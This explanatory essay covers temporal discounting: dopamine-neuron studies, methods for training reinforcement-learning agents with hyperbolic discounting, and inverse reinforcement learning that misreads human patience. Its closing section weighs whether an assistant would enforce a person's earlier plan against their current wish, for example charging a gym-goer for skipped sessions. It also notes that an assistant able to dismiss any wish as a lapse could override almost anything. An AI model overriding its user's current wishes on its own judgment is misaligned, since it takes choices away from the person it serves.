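Two papers published together in *Nature* in 2025 examined individual dopamine neurons in mice. Paul Masset and colleagues recorded the neurons during two tasks. According to Harvard MCB's *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, each neuron's responses fitted exponential discounting at a fixed rate, which differed between neurons. This is much closer to what Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed than a difference between brain regions would be, because combining neurons with different rates could produce a hyperbolic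 discount curve.

Margarida Sousa and colleagues gave mice odours that predicted rewards of different sizes or delays. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) reports that, among dozens of dopamine neurons, some gave more weight to immediate rewards and others to delayed ones. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to late rewards. A neuron's discount rate may therefore stay constant across delays within a task but change between tasks.

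*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) cites two estimates of the discount factor γ per second: 0.56 from Masset's study and about 0.9 from Sousa's. A reward ten seconds away keeps 0.3 per cent of its value at the first rate and about 35 per cent at the second. Differences between the tasks might explain part of this gap.

Campbell and colleagues also looked for the mechanism that sets γ. They used light to activate neurons in the ventral striatum of untrained mice, and dopamine neurons responded with a burst of activity followed by a dip. The dopamine neurons thus subtracted the recent signal from the current one, as the prediction-error formula requires. The balance between the burst and the dip gave a γ of 0.53 per second.

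Discounting and average reward give different errors when the value estimate V holds steady. In continuous time, with no reward arriving, the discounted error is the rate of change of V plus V × ln γ. If γ is 0.53, the error is −0.63 when V stays at 1 and −1.27 when V stays at 2. The average-reward error is −g in both cases, where g is the average reward rate. Campbell and colleagues found that steady stimulation pushed dopamine below its baseline, and that stronger stimulation pushed it further below. The discounted formula therefore fits this circuit better, at least under artificial stimulation.

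Not everyone accepts that dopamine represents this kind of error. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, quotes the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri, who says the results don't rule out his alternative theory, in which dopamine indicates whether an event has a causal connection to a recent one.

### Working out when a reward will come

A range of discount rates can tell an animal more than a single rate could. With γ = 0.9 per second, very different prospects can have the same value, but a second learner with γ = 0.5 can distinguish them:

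| Expected reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 now | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 in 5 seconds | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 2 in 11.6 seconds | 0.59 | 0.0006 |

If a single reward is coming, the animal can work out the delay from the ratio of the values that two learners with different γ assign to it, and then work out the amount from either value. It needs more discount rates when rewards could come at several times. Working out ten unknown amounts at ten possible times generally requires at least ten values of γ. In practice, the impatient learners' values for distant rewards are so small that noise would hide them, so the timing would be most precise for the near future.

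The University of Geneva (2025), whose researchers worked with Masset, describes the result as a separate prediction of each reward and when it is expected. Instead of averaging its learners' values, an animal with this information could compare rewards per unit of time, or wait for a large reward when it is well fed and take a small, quick one when it is hungry. In simulations by Sousa and colleagues, agents that used this information made better choices when rewards or their own needs changed. The discount rates would then serve to measure time and needn't reflect impatience.

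### Average reward and the speed of action

Brief bursts of dopamine may help an animal learn, while slower changes in dopamine affect how energetically it acts. In 2007 Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw, Peter Dayan and a colleague proposed that the background level of dopamine represents the average reward g. Lloyd and Dayan explain that this level would signal how much reward the animal loses by acting slowly.

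Suppose a rat can press a lever repeatedly, and a press that takes τ seconds requires c/τ in effort. The press also uses time in which the rat could have earned gτ, where g is its average reward per second after subtracting effort. The sum, c/τ + gτ, is lowest when τ = √(c/g). If c is 1 and each press earns 1, the best pace is one press every 2 seconds, and g is 0.25. If each press earns 2, the best pace doubles to one press per second, and g quadruples to 1.

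Mohebi and colleagues' rats were keener to start a trial when recent rewards had been frequent. A discounting agent would also have a reason to hurry, so this doesn't show that the rats were maximising average reward. If a discounting agent expects a value of V when it finishes an action, finishing one step later reduces that value to γV, a loss of (1−γ)V. Lloyd and Dayan show that this loss plays the same role as g.

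The average reward and (1−γ)V are nearly equal when γ is close to 1. At lower values of γ, (1−γ)V rises as an animal approaches a goal, while the average reward stays the same. With γ = 0.98 per step, (1−γ)V is 0.0027 when a reward of 1 is a hundred steps away and 0.02 when the animal reaches it. Lloyd and Dayan used this rise to explain an experiment in which dopamine rose steadily as rats ran through a maze. Dopamine reached a similar peak in short and long mazes, and a higher one when the reward was larger.

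This rise fits a discounted model well, but Campbell and colleagues note that it could also be a series of prediction errors. The rise also doesn't rule out a separate signal for average reward. The method used in the maze experiment measures changes from a baseline that can drift, so it would have difficulty detecting a constant level.

### From neurons to preferences

These recordings show that hyperbolic choices don't require a hyperbolic mechanism in each neuron. But nobody has shown how the brain combines its different rates when an animal chooses, a question that Mohebi and colleagues leave open. If the brain mostly uses the dorsolateral striatum to guide movements and the ventral striatum to judge whether a reward is worth the work, it may never average their rates.

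The time scales are also far shorter than those in most studies of people. At γ = 0.9 per second, a reward one minute away keeps about 0.2 per cent of its value. Mohebi and colleagues' computer model of the ventral striatum used a much slower rate, at which value falls by about 63 per cent every 1,000 seconds. Even at that rate, a reward tomorrow would be practically worthless. Someone who prefers $550 in a year to $500 today must be using some other process, or representing the future payment in a way these experiments don't capture.

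Changing a circuit and measuring the effect on choices would give stronger evidence than recording alone. Mesa quotes another neuroscientist, Kauê Costa, who points out that Campbell and colleagues measured the mice's facial movements but didn't show that stimulation altered their choices. If shifting the balance between the burst and the dip made mice wait longer for a larger reward, that would show that this circuit helps cause impatience.

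Even repeating that experiment in people wouldn't settle what someone prefers. A person who plans to save and then spends might have one patient process and one impatient one, and a scan might show which was more active at each moment, but not whether the person regards the spending as a lapse or the plan as too strict.

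## Can a learning agent be built to discount as people do?

A designer can write any discount curve into an agent's objective, but the standard learning methods depend on the Bellman recursion, which assumes exponential weights. Researchers have found several ways to train agents with other curves. Two agents built by different methods can share a discount curve and still behave differently, because the curve alone doesn't determine whether an agent keeps to its plans.

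### Where the recursion fails

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 19 on Monday, 36 on Tuesday or 60 on Wednesday. It discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for delays of zero, one and two days. On Monday the rewards are worth 19, 18 and 20, so the agent plans to wait for Wednesday.

A one-step method works out what the agent's prospects will be worth on Tuesday and multiplies by a discount factor to get their worth on Monday. With exponential discounting, that factor is always γ, but here it differs between the 36 and the 60. Viewed from Tuesday, the 36 is worth 36 and the 60 is worth 30. Viewed from Monday, they are worth 18 and 20, so the factor is 1/2 for the 36 and 2/3 for the 60. An agent that used 1/2 for both would value the 60 at only 15 on Monday and take the 19.

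The Bellman equation also fails for choosing actions, because it assumes that the best action on Tuesday is part of the best plan on Monday. On Tuesday this agent prefers the 36, but Monday's plan requires it to wait. Lesmana and Pun (2021) describe both obstacles in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*. No natural recursion links values at different times, and the usual proof that each round of updates improves the policy fails.

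Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace the failure to the lack of one of two properties that exponential weights have. Write D(s,t) for the weight that an agent at time s gives to a reward at time t. A recursion requires the first property, that D(s,t) = D(s,u) × D(u,t) for every time u in between. In the example, the weight from Monday to Wednesday is 1/3, but going through Tuesday gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the agent kept using Monday's weight for each date, the factor from Tuesday to Wednesday would be 2/3, and the product would be 1/3. The recursion would then work, but with a different factor each day. Keeping the factor the same also requires the second property, that the weights depend only on delay. Only exponential weights have both properties, as in Strotz's theorem.

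### Learning many values at once

One approach keeps the exponential recursion but runs it with several discount factors. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea, which Kurth-Nelson and Redish had proposed for the brain, to deep learning. The agent uses ordinary Q-learning to learn a separate value for each of ten discount factors, then takes a weighted sum of the values that approximates hyperbolic discounting. In the three-reward example, ten learners with γ of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 would on Monday value the reward of 60 at an average of 19.95, close to the exact hyperbolic value of 20.

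The method is exact only if all the learners evaluate the same policy. Suppose instead that each learner's estimate is based on whichever Tuesday choice is best under its own γ. That choice is to wait for the 60 if γ is above 0.6, and to take the 36 otherwise. The average estimate for passing up the 19, over all values of γ from 0 to 1, is then 22.2, although neither available plan is worth more than 20.

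The agent is a naive planner. On Tuesday it combines its learners with the same weights as before, so it values the 60 at 30 and takes the 36.

Fedus and colleagues tested the approach in a small world called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path number i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The agent risks dying at each step, at a hazard rate it can't observe. The rate is constant within an episode but varies between episodes, averaging 0.05, with low rates the most likely, so the true value of a reward falls hyperbolically with distance. The combined learners estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while every agent with a single γ had an error of at least 0.566. An agent with γ = 0.975 chose the best path but misjudged the values of the others. For example, it would value a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.80, when the true value is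 1.67.

The advantage depends on knowing how the hazard varies. When all hazards up to a limit were equally likely, the hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975. The advantage also depends on learners with γ very near 1, which are the hardest to train. Lowering the highest γ from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

Fedus and colleagues then added the ten learners to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent, and improved its score on 14 of 19 games. A second version, which learned all ten values but acted on only one, did about as well, so hyperbolic behaviour doesn't explain the gain. Predicting rewards over several horizons seems to help the shared network learn useful features of the game. Across 60 games, the second version beat Rainbow on 39 and did worse on 18.

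*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) follows up this practical benefit by letting the agent learn how much weight to give each of ten discount factors in each state. The agent trained on three grid-world tasks in turn and scored between 36 and 40 points, about as well as the best single discount factor for each task. On the third task, however, it settled in only four of the ten runs on discount factors that work well alone. The agent learns its weights by predicting undiscounted reward, so they needn't resemble human discounting.

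### Adding the date to the state

Another repair treats elapsed time as part of the agent's state. Let D(t) be the weight that the agent gives, at the start, to a reward at time t. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s,t) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s,a) + D(t+1)/D(t) × expected V(next state, t+1)]

In the example, the factor from Monday to Tuesday is 1/2 and the factor from Tuesday to Wednesday is 2/3. On Tuesday the 60 is worth 40, which beats the 36, and on Monday that 40 is worth 20, which beats the 19. The agent therefore waits and collects the 60. Because it never resets its weights, it behaves like a pre-committed planner, although nothing binds it to the plan. However, this makes the problem larger. With 100 states and 1,000 steps, a table needs 100,000 values instead of 100.

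In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) developed a continuous-time version. They treated D(t) as the chance that the task is still running at time t, so the factor in the equation becomes a hazard rate that changes with time. A neural network represents V, and training adjusts it until the equation holds at randomly chosen states and times. The total value must be finite, which rules out the simple hyperbola if rewards continue forever. They therefore used steeper curves such as 1/(1+t)³.

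In one test problem, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or put it in an account that pays interest for as long as the task lasts. With weights of 1/(1+t)³, the hazard falls from 3 per unit of time at the start to 3/(1+t) at time t, when the expected time remaining is (1+t)/2. Investing one unit at an interest rate i then brings an expected reward of i(1+t)/2, while spending it brings 1. At an interest rate of 0.5, the agent should spend until time 3 and then invest (ignoring a cap on the account). If the hazard stayed at 3, the expected time remaining would always be 1/3, and the agent would never invest at that interest rate.

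Schultheis and colleagues call this switch a preference reversal, but the agent intended it from the start.

### Time and risk together

Moghimi and colleagues built an agent that combines many exponential learners and keeps to its original plan by tracking elapsed time. As the episode goes on, the agent multiplies each learner's weight by γᵗ, where γ is that learner's discount factor and t is the time elapsed, and then rescales the weights. By Tuesday, the patient learners have more influence, so the agent values the reward of 60 at 40 instead of 30.

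They compared this agent with a version that uses the same hyperbolic curve but applies its original weights afresh at every step, as in the 2019 method. The agent that kept its original plan scored higher on 39 of 50 Atari games after 40 million frames of training, with a median gain of 18 per cent and a mean gain of 40 per cent. Giving the other version access to the elapsed time didn't close the gap. However, some of the advantage may come from the agent becoming more far-sighted during each game, since game scores aren't discounted.

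Their framework also allows for aversion to risk. How an agent feels about a gamble can depend on what it has already won, so the state must include a running total of past rewards as well as the time. In a small example, the agent chooses one of six targets, with target 1 the nearest and target 6 the furthest. Targets 1 and 2 offer an even chance of 40 or 70, respectively, and otherwise nothing. Target 4 pays 20 for certain, and the other three pay at least 10. The best choice depends on both time and risk:

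| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Target 2 | Target 1 |
| Moderately averse | Target 3 | Target 5 |
| Strongly averse | Target 4 | Target 6 |

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target, but makes the risk-averse agents choose more distant ones. Hyperbolic discounting halves a reward's value after the first step, which favours the nearest gamble. After the first few steps, each further step reduces the value by less than the 20 per cent that an exponential agent applies. The risk-averse agents have already rejected the two near gambles, so they gain by going further. A person's choices can therefore look patient or impatient under the same discount curve, depending on their attitude to risk.

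### A plan that no later self would change

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe how a sophisticated planner can find its plan by working backward. On Wednesday the agent takes the 60 if it has waited until then. On Tuesday it takes the 36, because Wednesday's 60 is worth only 30 to it that day. On Monday it knows that waiting would bring the 36, which is worth 18 to it that day, so it takes the 19. The sophisticated planner collects the smallest reward here, since the naive one collects 36 and the pre-committed one 60.

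A naive agent can find the same plan by watching its own behaviour. In Hu and Zhou's procedure, the agent runs through the problem, records what it did at each step, and then chooses again, assuming its later selves will repeat those actions. In the example, the agent first waits on Monday and takes the 36 on Tuesday. In the next round it expects to do this again, so it takes the 19 instead. Choices near the end are correct from the start, and each round corrects at least one earlier step, so a problem with T periods needs at most T−1 rounds.

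Longer plans require more calculation because the agent can't reuse Tuesday's valuation on Monday. It has to know which rewards its later selves will collect and weigh each of them again. A task with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of a valuation date and a possible reward date. Lesmana and Pun include this reweighing in a learning algorithm that improves the last decision first and then moves back one step at a time. They prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds at a plan that no single self would want to change. They restrict it to tasks with a known final date and test it on a portfolio problem.

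Lattimore and Hutter show that, in a general setting, an agent which knows its discounting is inconsistent always has a policy in which each self acts optimally given what its later selves will do. In continuous time, no self comes immediately next, because there is another moment between any two. Ekeland and Lazrak therefore let each self control its actions for a short period, then shrink that period to zero. Their version of the Bellman equation is harder to solve because it has an extra term that depends on the whole future path.

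### Choosing actions without a value function

Ko and Huh avoid the recursion. Their method first trains a rough policy on simulated runs. When the agent has to act, it simulates many more runs from its current state, discounting from the present. To get the marginal value of the state, it calculates how much a small change in the state would alter the discounted total in each run, then averages the results. The agent then picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state, using the marginal value to weigh that effect.

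For example, suppose an agent is deciding how fast to spend its wealth, and spending at rate c brings a reward of log c. If the simulations show that an extra unit of wealth is worth 0.5, the agent maximises log c − 0.5c, so it spends at a rate of 2.

If the discount weights allow a recursion, the method aims at the best plan. Otherwise it aims at a sophisticated planner's policy. Ko and Huh tested it on problems with known solutions and measured the average distance from the correct policy:

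| Discounting | PPO | Network fitted to the value equation | Rough policy alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that keep to their dates | 0.22 | 1.65 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| Hyperbolic, counted from the present | 0.47 | 0.067 | 0.23 | 0.0035 |
| Hyperbolic, with k changing over time | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.0064 |

The rows come from different tasks, and the middle one shows errors in spending only. The full method did best in every row, but it had more information than PPO, which learns from experience without access to the simulator's derivatives. The comparison with the rough policy is fairer, since both use the simulator. The final step reduced the rough policy's error by 59 to 98 per cent.

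### What each method costs

| Method | Kind of planner | Requirements | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues | Naive | Ten value estimates on a shared network | Little more than for one estimate |
| Schultheis and colleagues | Pre-committed | A known model and a finite set of actions | 30 to 50 minutes on eight processor cores for small problems |
| Moghimi and colleagues | Pre-committed | Elapsed time and past rewards as inputs | Must learn a full range of possible returns, not just the mean |
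| Lesmana and Pun | Sophisticated | A known final date | Grows with the number of pairs of dates |
| Ko and Huh | Pre-committed or sophisticated, depending on the weights | A simulator that supplies derivatives | Under 0.02 seconds per decision after training |

### Reasons to build one

One reason to build such an agent is to model people, as Schultheis and colleagues intend. The model needs the right kind of planner as well as the right discount curve. The Berkeley students in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment chose less work than they had planned. An agent that keeps its original weights would have stuck to its plan, and so would a sophisticated one. Only a naive planner would have cut the work when the day came. Even a naive planner with hyperbolic weights can't reproduce subadditivity. And if much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from mistakes in valuation, as Enke and colleagues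 argue, these agents produce it by a different mechanism than people do.

Unknown hazards are a better reason to use hyperbolic weights, but the agent must then track elapsed time, because the expected hazard falls the longer the agent survives. In Pathworld it would fall from 0.05 per step to about 0.008 after 100 steps. The time-dependent recursion adjusts for this automatically, while an agent that resets its weights would keep acting as if the hazard were 0.05. This weakness couldn't appear in Pathworld because the agents there made only one choice. If the risk depends on the agent's own actions, as in Bellman's gold-mine problem, the designer has to put it into the model of the task rather than the discount weights.

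An agent might also act for someone who discounts hyperbolically. Lesmana and Pun prefer a sophisticated plan here, because the person may want to re-evaluate the agent's plan as circumstances change. In the example, an assistant with a sophisticated plan would take the 19 on Monday, although the person would rather it waited for the 60, which is worth 20 to them that day. If the person can't intervene on Tuesday, the assistant could wait for the 60. If they can, they will probably tell it to take the 36, which is worth only 18 to them on Monday, so taking the 19 would have been better.

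## What goes wrong when a machine misjudges human patience?

An assistant that acts for someone has to work out what that person wants, and the person's behaviour is often the best evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that look for rewards that would explain this behaviour. For example, researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

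To infer people's rewards from their actions, a machine needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. A common one is that people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value, as in Q-learning, and τ sets how noisy their choices are. Since Q depends on the discount factor γ, a machine that is wrong about γ can infer the wrong rewards.

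Misjudging people's patience may do no harm if the machine only has to copy them in familiar situations, but it matters more in new ones. Rawat and Rust explain that economists infer preferences partly to predict the effects of policies with no close precedent, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. Someone who buys a cheap car that uses a lot of fuel might expect to drive very little, or might expect to drive a lot but discount future fuel bills heavily. The purchase is the same either way, but a higher fuel tax would hurt the person who drives a lot much more.

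### The unused gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes a person who can buy a gym membership for 1 or go home. At the next step, a member can either go home, which is worth 0, or exercise, which takes 16 in effort and brings a benefit of 30 one step later.

Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On the day of purchase, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. (This is a naive planner. A pre-committed one would exercise, and a sophisticated one wouldn't join.)

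Now suppose a machine sees the person join and go home. It knows the price and the effort, but not whether the person gets a benefit of 30 from exercise or no benefit at all. If τ is 0.5, the probability of this behaviour is:

| Assumed discounting | If exercise brings a benefit of 30 | If exercise brings no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | About 3 in 10 billion | 12% |
| Hyperbolic, naive | 78% | 12% |

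Under the exponential model, someone who expected the benefit would value exercising at −16 + 27 = 11 and would almost never go home. A machine using this model therefore infers that exercise does nothing for this person and that they joined by mistake. Under the hyperbolic model, the benefit of 30 is a better explanation than no benefit, by more than 6 to 1. An assistant that assumed exponential discounting might cancel the membership, while one that assumed hyperbolic discounting might offer to book a session with a friend.

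Lowering γ doesn't help the exponential model explain why someone would pay for the membership and then go home. If γ is below 0.53, the model predicts that someone who expects the benefit will go home, but it also predicts that they wouldn't have paid for the membership.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Even a machine with the right discount curve may be unable to identify the rewards. Another person might enjoy having a membership, which is worth 1 to them after its price. The effort of exercising is worth −1 to them, and it brings no benefit. If they are also a naive hyperbolic discounter, joining is worth 1 more than not joining, and exercising is worth 1 less than going home. Those differences are the same for the person who gets a benefit of 30, so the two people behave identically at every level of noise, however long the machine watches. But a patient adviser with γ = 0.9 should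 tell the person who gets the benefit to exercise and the other to go home.

Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is very general. They allowed any discount curve that starts at 1, but mostly considered tasks that always end, because an endless hyperbolic sum can be infinite. For noisy versions of the pre-committed, naive and sophisticated planners, they asked which rewards would still fit the planner's behavior after unlimited observation. For naive and sophisticated planners, two sets of rewards are indistinguishable exactly when switching from one to the other changes the values of all actions in any given state by the same amount.

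This ambiguity is harmless if the machine only has to predict the same person in the same environment, but it can matter if the machine plans with a different discount curve from the person's. If the two curves give different weights to the next step, then in nearly every environment, for any set of rewards there is another that produces the same behaviour in the person but requires a different policy from the machine. If the curves agree on the next step and differ later, as a hyperbola with k = 1 and an exponential with γ = 0.5 do, the problem still arises in some environments.

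Switching the machine to average reward doesn't avoid this. Skalse and Abate note that if all episodes have the same length, maximising the average is equivalent to weighting every step equally, and their results also cover equal weighting.

The proofs show that a misleading explanation can fit the same behaviour as the true one, but they don't show that it is plausible. Other information can rule it out. In the gym case, if the machine knows that joining has a reward of −1 and going home has a reward of 0, only rewards of −16 for exercise and 30 for the benefit fit the person's exact choice probabilities. Watching behaviour is therefore more useful when the machine can also ask questions or look up prices.

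### A slightly wrong discount factor

A machine runs into a similar problem with exponential discounters if it assumes the wrong γ. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a machine generally needs exactly the right γ to guarantee that the rewards it infers have the same optimal policies as the true ones. They presumed that a nearly correct γ would give similar policies.

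*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can lead a machine to infer a reward function far from the true one. The paper uses a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in γ, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be about 0.5, which is close to the distance between most unrelated pairs.

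For example, suppose a person with γ = 0.9 can take 5 now, or wait and get nothing now and 6 at the next step. Waiting is worth 5.4, so they wait. They would make the same choice, with the same noise, if waiting brought 90 now and −94 at the next step, because 90 − 0.9 × 94 is also 5.4. A machine that uses γ = 0.91 values the two versions of waiting at 5.46 and 4.46. It should recommend waiting in the first case and taking the 5 in the second, but it can't infer from the person's behaviour which case it is in.

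A machine that favours simple rewards would probably reject a reward of 90 followed by a loss of 94, which is a strange way to describe most choices. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single counterexample is enough, and that restricting the possible rewards might help. For instance, if only one event brings reward, an error in γ doesn't change which policies are optimal. Mistakes about noise are much less serious. If the machine has the wrong τ but the rest of its model is correct, the inferred rewards still rank every policy correctly.

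### Inferring lapses along with preferences

A machine can also infer how a person discounts the future. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gave an early demonstration with a small map of restaurants. The program compared many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, with the person either naive or sophisticated, and weighted each combination by how well it explained the person's route.

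One walker heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. If the walker is naive, they probably value the café more, but not by enough to resist the donuts once they are close. Another walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop, as a sophisticated planner might.

In the main test, a person chose donuts on two walks and the café on one. A program that assumed consistent preferences inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The program that allowed for temptation gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split and is weak evidence that people attribute the donut visits to temptation. It does suggest that many judges don't simply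 count choices.

Both the program and the judges gave temptation less weight as an explanation when the walker might not have known which restaurants were open. A walker who passes one donut shop and enters another may not know that the first is open. The same route can therefore reflect impatience or ignorance, and a machine that models only one of them will overestimate it.

Evans and colleagues also warn that good predictions aren't enough. A program might predict a smoker's next cigarette very accurately and still miss that the smoker wants to quit.

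People may neglect distant rewards because they don't plan that far ahead, even if they care about them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), Kim, Jeong and colleagues developed a method that infers one set of rewards but lets how far people look ahead vary with the situation. They tested it on 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. In new episodes, it correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of actions in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the overtaking task, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

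That is good evidence that assuming limited foresight helps predict behaviour over seconds, but it doesn't show that the inferred rewards are right. We may not even be able to tell from predictive accuracy how far people look ahead. Kim and colleagues mention that in the Google Maps work, a model that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with an infinite horizon.

People also change as they learn. Unlike earlier work by Evans and colleagues and others, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does not assume that a person's policy stays fixed. Someone who joins a gym in January and cancels in March may simply have learned how rarely they go.

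Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to compare two recordings of a machine's behaviour. A common method gives each step a reward and assumes that people prefer the recording with the higher total. But someone who likes improvement, as many people do when choosing between salaries, will prefer rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The totals are equal, so the method has to attribute the preference to something else in the recording. Pitis also pointed out in 2019 that if the machine took a risk and got lucky, it is unclear whether people should judge the decision or the result.

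### Two people with different patience

Even a machine that knows exactly how patient everyone is must still combine their wishes, and a weighted sum of exponential discount functions with different rates isn't exponential, as Millner and Heal's example of a group planner showed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the consequences with a person torn between work and play. The same numbers can describe a household robot that serves Alice and Bob.

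Each day the robot can do chores, which are worth 0.3 to Alice, or play games, which are worth 0.5 to Bob. Alice's γ is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. The robot adds up their discounted values:

| Plan | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games every day | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chores every day | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Games today, then chores | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Games for two days, then chores | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

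The robot plays games today and plans to start the chores tomorrow. But the next day it does the same calculation, so it plays games again. It never does the chores and ends up with the worst plan in the table, although Alice and Bob are each consistent.

Pitis proves that fixed weights can't solve this in general. Suppose the robot must satisfy the axioms of expected utility, keep to its plans, and be indifferent between two plans whenever Alice and Bob both are. If Alice finds two plans equally good, only Bob's preference can decide between them, so the robot has to discount the difference at Bob's rate. If Bob finds two plans equally good, it has to discount at Alice's rate. It can't do both. (The proof also requires that both people count and that the method works whatever they prefer.)

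The solution, as for Millner and Heal's planner, is to keep the weights that the original plan set for each person on each date. After a day of games, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. Chores from then on are worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while another day of games followed by chores is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the robot starts the chores as planned. To do this, it only has to remember one extra number per person.

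However, Bob soon has almost no say, even if he wants to play as much as ever. Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights at each step are a mixture of the inherited weights and people's current ones. In a test, the person torn between work and play gradually comes to want play about once every ten steps:

| Share given to inherited weights | What the agent does | Value by the original standards |
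|---|---|---|
| 100% | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |
| 98% | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every ten | 3.198 |
| 50% | Plays for 3 steps, then every ten | 2.932 |
| 0% | Plays for 5 steps, then every ten | 2.635 |

With a share of 98 per cent, the original planner loses almost nothing by letting later wishes take over because it barely values the distant future, but a more patient planner would lose more.

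### The person now or the person later

The gym-goer's wishes conflict in a similar way. On the day of purchase they want to exercise, and at the gym they want to go home. An assistant could hold them to the plan, perhaps by charging them for missed sessions. Skalse and Abate point out that the "best" policy has no single meaning when preferences are inconsistent, and they don't choose among the possible meanings.

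The best argument for enforcing the plan is that the wish to go home is brief. With the hyperbolic weights in the example, the person wants to go through with the session on every day before it, and objects only when the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away. The smoker who regrets each cigarette is in a similar position. An assistant that always obeys the latest wish will act on whatever the person wants when tempted, and its speed could make lapses easier.

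On the other side, the person at the gym is the one who has to make the effort, and they may know more than when they joined, for example that their knee hurts or that the classes are dull. The original plan could have been the mistake, since people can also abandon plans because they were too optimistic when they made them. Pitis argues that strict consistency binds people forever to the first set of preferences, and that they shouldn't be stuck carrying out the preferences of their ancestors. The machine's evidence is also weak, because the person might get nothing from exercise and just like having a membership. Enforcing the plan would then make them suffer for no reason. If an assistant can dismiss any current wish as a lapse, it can justify overriding almost anything the person wants.

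Weighting every moment equally doesn't resolve the conflict between them. Pitis considers averaging the discounted values at all times, which for a fixed policy amounts to maximising average reward. In the example of work and play, this objective favours working forever. Playing once at the start would raise the value at the first moment without lowering it at any later one, but it wouldn't change the average.

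The mirror experiments suggest that part of people's apparent impatience is error, which is easier to handle because an assistant can show the calculation and leave the choice to the person. An assistant can also ask about commitment in advance, for example by offering the gym-goer a free but binding booking when they join. Someone who expects a benefit of 30 loses nothing by accepting, because they already plan to go. Someone who only likes having the membership would refuse, since the booking would force them to exercise for nothing. Their responses let the machine distinguish two people it couldn't tell apart by watching them, and anyone who accepts has consented before the conflict begins. This doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the person accepts the booking and then, at the door of the gym, asks to cancel it.
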